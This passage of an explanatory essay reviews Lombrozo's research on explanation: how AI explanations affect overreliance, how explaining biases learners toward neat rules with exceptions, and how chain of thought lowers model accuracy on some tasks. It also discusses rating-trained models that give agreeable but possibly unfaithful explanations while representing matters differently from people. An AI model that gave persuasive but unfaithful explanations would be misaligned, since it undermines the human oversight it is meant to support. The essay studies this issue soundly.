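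These results count against the simple hope that people can oversee an AI as long as its reasons make sense to them. However, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on incorrect responses when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. When the mazes were hard, an explanation that made the AI's answer easier to check reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. The useful explanations in these cases gave people a way to find the error, which a persuasive account of why the answer was right did not. But the solution to a maze is easier to check than the answers to many of the questions people ask an AI.

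Defenders of the psychological research can reply that designers who know people's preferences can test for the resulting errors and correct them. The experiments partly support this reply. Showing the students how many aliens had both diseases removed most of their bias toward the single-disease explanation. In the jargon study, Cruz and Lombrozo asked people a follow-up question that a circular explanation couldn't help them answer, and jargon's advantage in satisfaction fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55. In another experiment, having people write their own explanations reduced it from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Roughly half of the advantage remained, even though people had just encountered the gap that the jargon concealed.

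The correction also takes deliberate effort, whereas training on ratings can produce the bias without anyone noticing. A company that judges its explanations by user satisfaction would conclude that the follow-up question makes its product worse. To find out whether the explanations help, it would have to include answers it knows are wrong and count how often people catch them. Even that test wouldn't show whether the explanations are faithful, because a person can catch a wrong answer without learning how the machine arrived at it.

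## Whether explaining helps people and AI models learn the right thing

Students who explain a text to themselves usually learn more than students who just read it twice. Lombrozo's account of why starts from the philosophical idea that explaining something means showing how it fits a general pattern. For example, saying that Bob has a cold because he caught germs from someone treats his cold as one instance of how germs spread. People who try to explain something will therefore look for a pattern, and a pattern that covers more cases makes a better explanation. Explaining should therefore improve learning when the pattern is real, but it should hurt learning when there is no real pattern to find.

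### Looking for the broader rule

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed people eight alien robots, four "glorps" and four "drents". Most glorps had square bodies and most drents had round ones, so sorting by body shape gave the right answer for six of the eight. Sorting by foot shape worked for all eight, because every glorp had pointy feet and every drent had flat ones. The foot rule was harder to notice because no two robots had exactly the same feet.

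In each of three experiments, one group explained why robots might be glorps or drents, and a comparison group studied the robots in some other way.

| What the comparison group did | Explainers who found the foot rule | Others who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Described the robots | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| Thought aloud | 48 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Studied as they liked | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

In the third experiment, both groups thought it about equally likely that a single feature separated the robots, which suggests that the instruction to explain did more than hint that there was a rule to find. In the first experiment, the people who described the robots reported one of the two rules slightly more often than the explainers did, but usually the worse one. Most explainers still missed the foot rule. The describers also remembered most of the individual robots better, although the later experiments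 found no difference in memory.

Williams and Lombrozo predicted that explaining would mislead people when there was no true pattern, or when they had seen too few cases to find one. They suggested conspiracy theories as a possible example.

### Patterns with exceptions

In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) tested the prediction on 240 people, who learned to sort ten vehicles into two invented categories. Each vehicle had its own color, so anyone who memorized the colors could sort perfectly. The vehicles also had features suited to a cold or a warm climate, such as heavy insulation. For half of the participants, these features always matched the category, and for the others they didn't match for two vehicles in every round. While studying, participants either explained each vehicle's category aloud or said whatever came to mind. They repeated the list until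 they got all ten right or had done 15 rounds.

When the climate rule had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never completed a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Both groups talked, so talking can't account for the difference. The explainers learned the climate features better and the colors worse. When the rule was reliable, the explainers were slightly faster, but not significantly.

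A second experiment, with 164 people, is closer to the problem of learning what someone values. Participants learned which of ten people often gave to charity. Names and photographs identified each person, while age and personality suggested general rules. In one version, each rule had two exceptions, and people who explained as they went made more errors than people who expected to explain later (d = 0.54, a medium-sized effect). The gap was clearest on the exceptions and remained in the fifth and last round. Williams and colleagues pointed out that ignoring exceptions can help when the data are noisy, because some exceptions are accidents.

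Exceptions to a rule could bother explainers because they make predictions less accurate, or because they make the rule less neat. Kon and Lombrozo tried to separate these reasons in *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction* in 2017, while Lombrozo was still at Berkeley. They invented eight creatures that ate either flies or crabs. Snout direction correctly sorted all eight by diet, and habitat sorted six. In one version, the two exceptions to the habitat rule were both newborns, recognizable by their green color, so "habitat, except for newborns" also gave perfect predictions. Explainers who wanted only accuracy could have used that rule without looking for the snout pattern.

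Explainers found the snout rule more often overall in both experiments (319 and 103 people), and the newborn version did not significantly weaken the effect. However, the effect was not significant in either experiment among people who saw only the newborn version (p = .17 and p = .10). The title is therefore stronger than the data support, and some explainers may have been satisfied with an accurate rule that had exceptions.

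None of these experiments is about value alignment, so the following example is an inference. Suppose a scheduling assistant sees someone decline eight of ten requests for evening calls and accept two, both from their daughter's school. An assistant that looks for one neat rule will conclude that the person keeps evenings free, and will decline the school's next call. The rule fits 80% of the choices but is wrong about the ones the person may care about most.

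Inverse reinforcement learning could make the same mistake if its reward function depended only on the hour of the call. Under noisily rational choice, the two acceptances would then count as random errors, although they may have been the most deliberate of the ten choices. An assistant that memorized every exception would make the opposite mistake and treat real slips as things the person wanted. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) makes the general point that any real-world learner must balance rules against exceptions.

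### Agreeing for different reasons

The assistant's rule agrees with the person on about eight calls in ten, which could look like good alignment. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), which Lombrozo and Griffiths co-wrote, offers a way to describe the problem by distinguishing divergence, a difference in what two minds conclude, from representational misalignment, a difference in how they represent the subject. Representational misalignment is narrower than a failure of value alignment, though it could cause one.

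Divergence is easy to measure. If Galileo gave a probability of 0.95 to the claim that the sun is the center of the universe, and Pope Urban VIII gave it 0.05, their divergence was 0.9. But early supporters of the sun-centered and Earth-centered systems made similar predictions about the apparent positions of the planets, using very different models. More data did not necessarily settle the matter. For example, stars look the same size all year, which is what people would see if Earth stayed at the center, always equally far from them, or if Earth moved but the stars were so distant that its orbit made no visible difference.

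Researchers can detect representational misalignment by asking each party how similar pairs of things are and comparing the answers. In the scheduling example, the assistant would rate the school's call as similar to an evening sales call, while the person might rate it closer to a family dinner. Researchers would see the difference before the assistant declined anything.

Oktar and colleagues argue that training language models on human ratings reduces only divergence, because it rewards outputs that the raters agree with. A model could learn to give the expected answers while representing the subject very differently, and training would have removed the disagreements that might have revealed the difference. They therefore want models to be able to express disagreement while remaining usable. Their argument is theoretical, though they cite a finding that training on human labels can make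 a model more accurate while making its representations less like people's. A different representation is not always a fault, since an assistant could represent a calendar in a way nobody would recognize and still make the right decisions.

### Chain of thought

Chain of thought is the closest language models come to explaining something to themselves. Lombrozo's *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024) treats it as a case of learning by thinking, which means gaining knowledge without new outside information. People do this by explaining, reasoning, drawing analogies and running mental simulations. In her AI example, GPT-4 first gave the wrong answer when asked whether 420 is 60% of 700, then multiplied 700 by 0.6 and corrected it.

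Lombrozo argues that a mind can learn from what it already contains because thinking puts that information into a more usable form. For example, someone who rewrites a Roman numeral in Arabic digits can see at once whether it is even. She cites evidence that chain of thought helps language models by connecting facts that rarely appeared together in the training data, through short steps that are each more reliable than a single large one. Such thinking doesn't guarantee a true result, and she lists the question of when it leads people and machines astray as still open.

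*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) took six tasks on which thinking in words makes people do worse and tested whether chain of thought did the same to AI models. Lombrozo and Griffiths, both listed as Center faculty, co-wrote the paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Its acknowledgments credit Microsoft and the NOMIS Foundation but do not mention the Center.

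It did so on three of them. In the first, a model received 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and had to classify a new string as following those rules or not. In the second, it received an image of a face and had to find the same person among five candidates who all fit one verbal description. The third was the 2013 vehicle task, with license plates instead of colors as the unique feature. The table gives results without chain of thought, then with it.

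| Model | Letter strings, correct | Faces, correct | Vehicles, rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% → 62.0% | 66.0% → 54.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% → 57.1% | not tested | not tested |

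Guessing would score 50% on the strings and 20% on the faces. Three other Llama models lost about two points each on the strings. Two versions of InternVL2 also did worse on the faces with chain of thought, but both scored below chance even without it, so their results mean little.

The paper's most prominent number, a 36.3-point drop on the strings, comes from comparing two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, whose built-in reasoning the researchers could not switch off, scored 57.7% on a subset of the problems, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%. GPT-4o's own score dropped 23.1 points when it used chain of thought, which is better evidence of the effect of chain of thought.

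On the other three tasks the human pattern did not carry over consistently:

- People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score on one set of such problems from 53.2% to 93.9%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 55.6% to 81.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% and Claude 3 Opus from 62.7% to 58.8%.
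- People judge how far two glasses can tilt before they spill better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Five models scored between 31% and 42% on a multiple-choice version, and chain of thought made no significant difference to any of them.
- People who deliberate over a long list of facts about apartments can choose worse than people who are distracted. Chain of thought mostly helped the models, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 81% to 95% when the best apartment was clearly better. Llama 3.1 70B did far worse, because it often failed to give an answer at all.

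Liu and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences between people and models. The models were trained on a great deal of logic, had no experience of moving a glass, and could access every fact about the apartments at once. They also acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models might have removed whatever makes people fail.

### How far the resemblance goes

The three successes may be evidence that human psychology predicts where models will fail. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without chain of thought. None of 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier set showed as large an average drop in performance. This supports using psychology to find failures, but the 50 results come from only six tasks and are less independent than the calculation assumes.

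The vehicle task gives the best evidence of a shared cause. With chain of thought, GPT-4o leveled off at about eight in ten vehicles classified correctly, the same share that the general rule gets right. Random mistakes from long reasoning would not explain why it stopped there. Other researchers have since found similar effects. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could infer the hidden rules of games. On one unusual chess rule, models without built-in reasoning were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models using chain of thought sometimes treated generalizations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly", as if they allowed none.

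Two differences weaken the parallel with the 2013 experiment, though. In that experiment, both groups talked but only one explained, so the researchers could attribute the harm to explaining. Liu and colleagues compared models that reasoned with models that answered immediately, and that comparison can't show whether the damage comes from explaining or would come from any reasoning. Their models also reasoned before each guess, whereas the people explained after learning the answer.

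Models also make the opposite mistake. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave a separate rule for each example in a visual puzzle when one general rule would have covered them all. Some proposed causes of failure do not come from psychology. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) traces errors in long reasoning to limits on a model's attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier text.

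Web searches turn up no rerun of the six tasks on 2026 models, so the current size of the drops is unknown. Newer studies still support the broader finding that more reasoning can hurt. *BrainBench* (2026), which tested models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6, reports that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links longer reasoning to failure on questions about what other people believe. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that longer reasoning was not just a sign of harder questions.

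Human psychology seems better at suggesting which tasks to test than at forecasting the results. Forecasting requires knowing whether a model shares the human limitation behind a failure, and when a forecast is wrong, it is easy to find a difference between people and the model that explains why. In her 2024 article, Lombrozo also expects that as machines overcome human limits on memory and time, they will differ more from people in how they learn by thinking.

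In the vehicle task, chain of thought did as well as answering directly once the researchers firmly told the models to match license plates. But they could give that instruction only because they knew which clue had no exceptions. The developer of a scheduling assistant doesn't know in advance that calls from the school matter, and the person using it may never have thought to say so.
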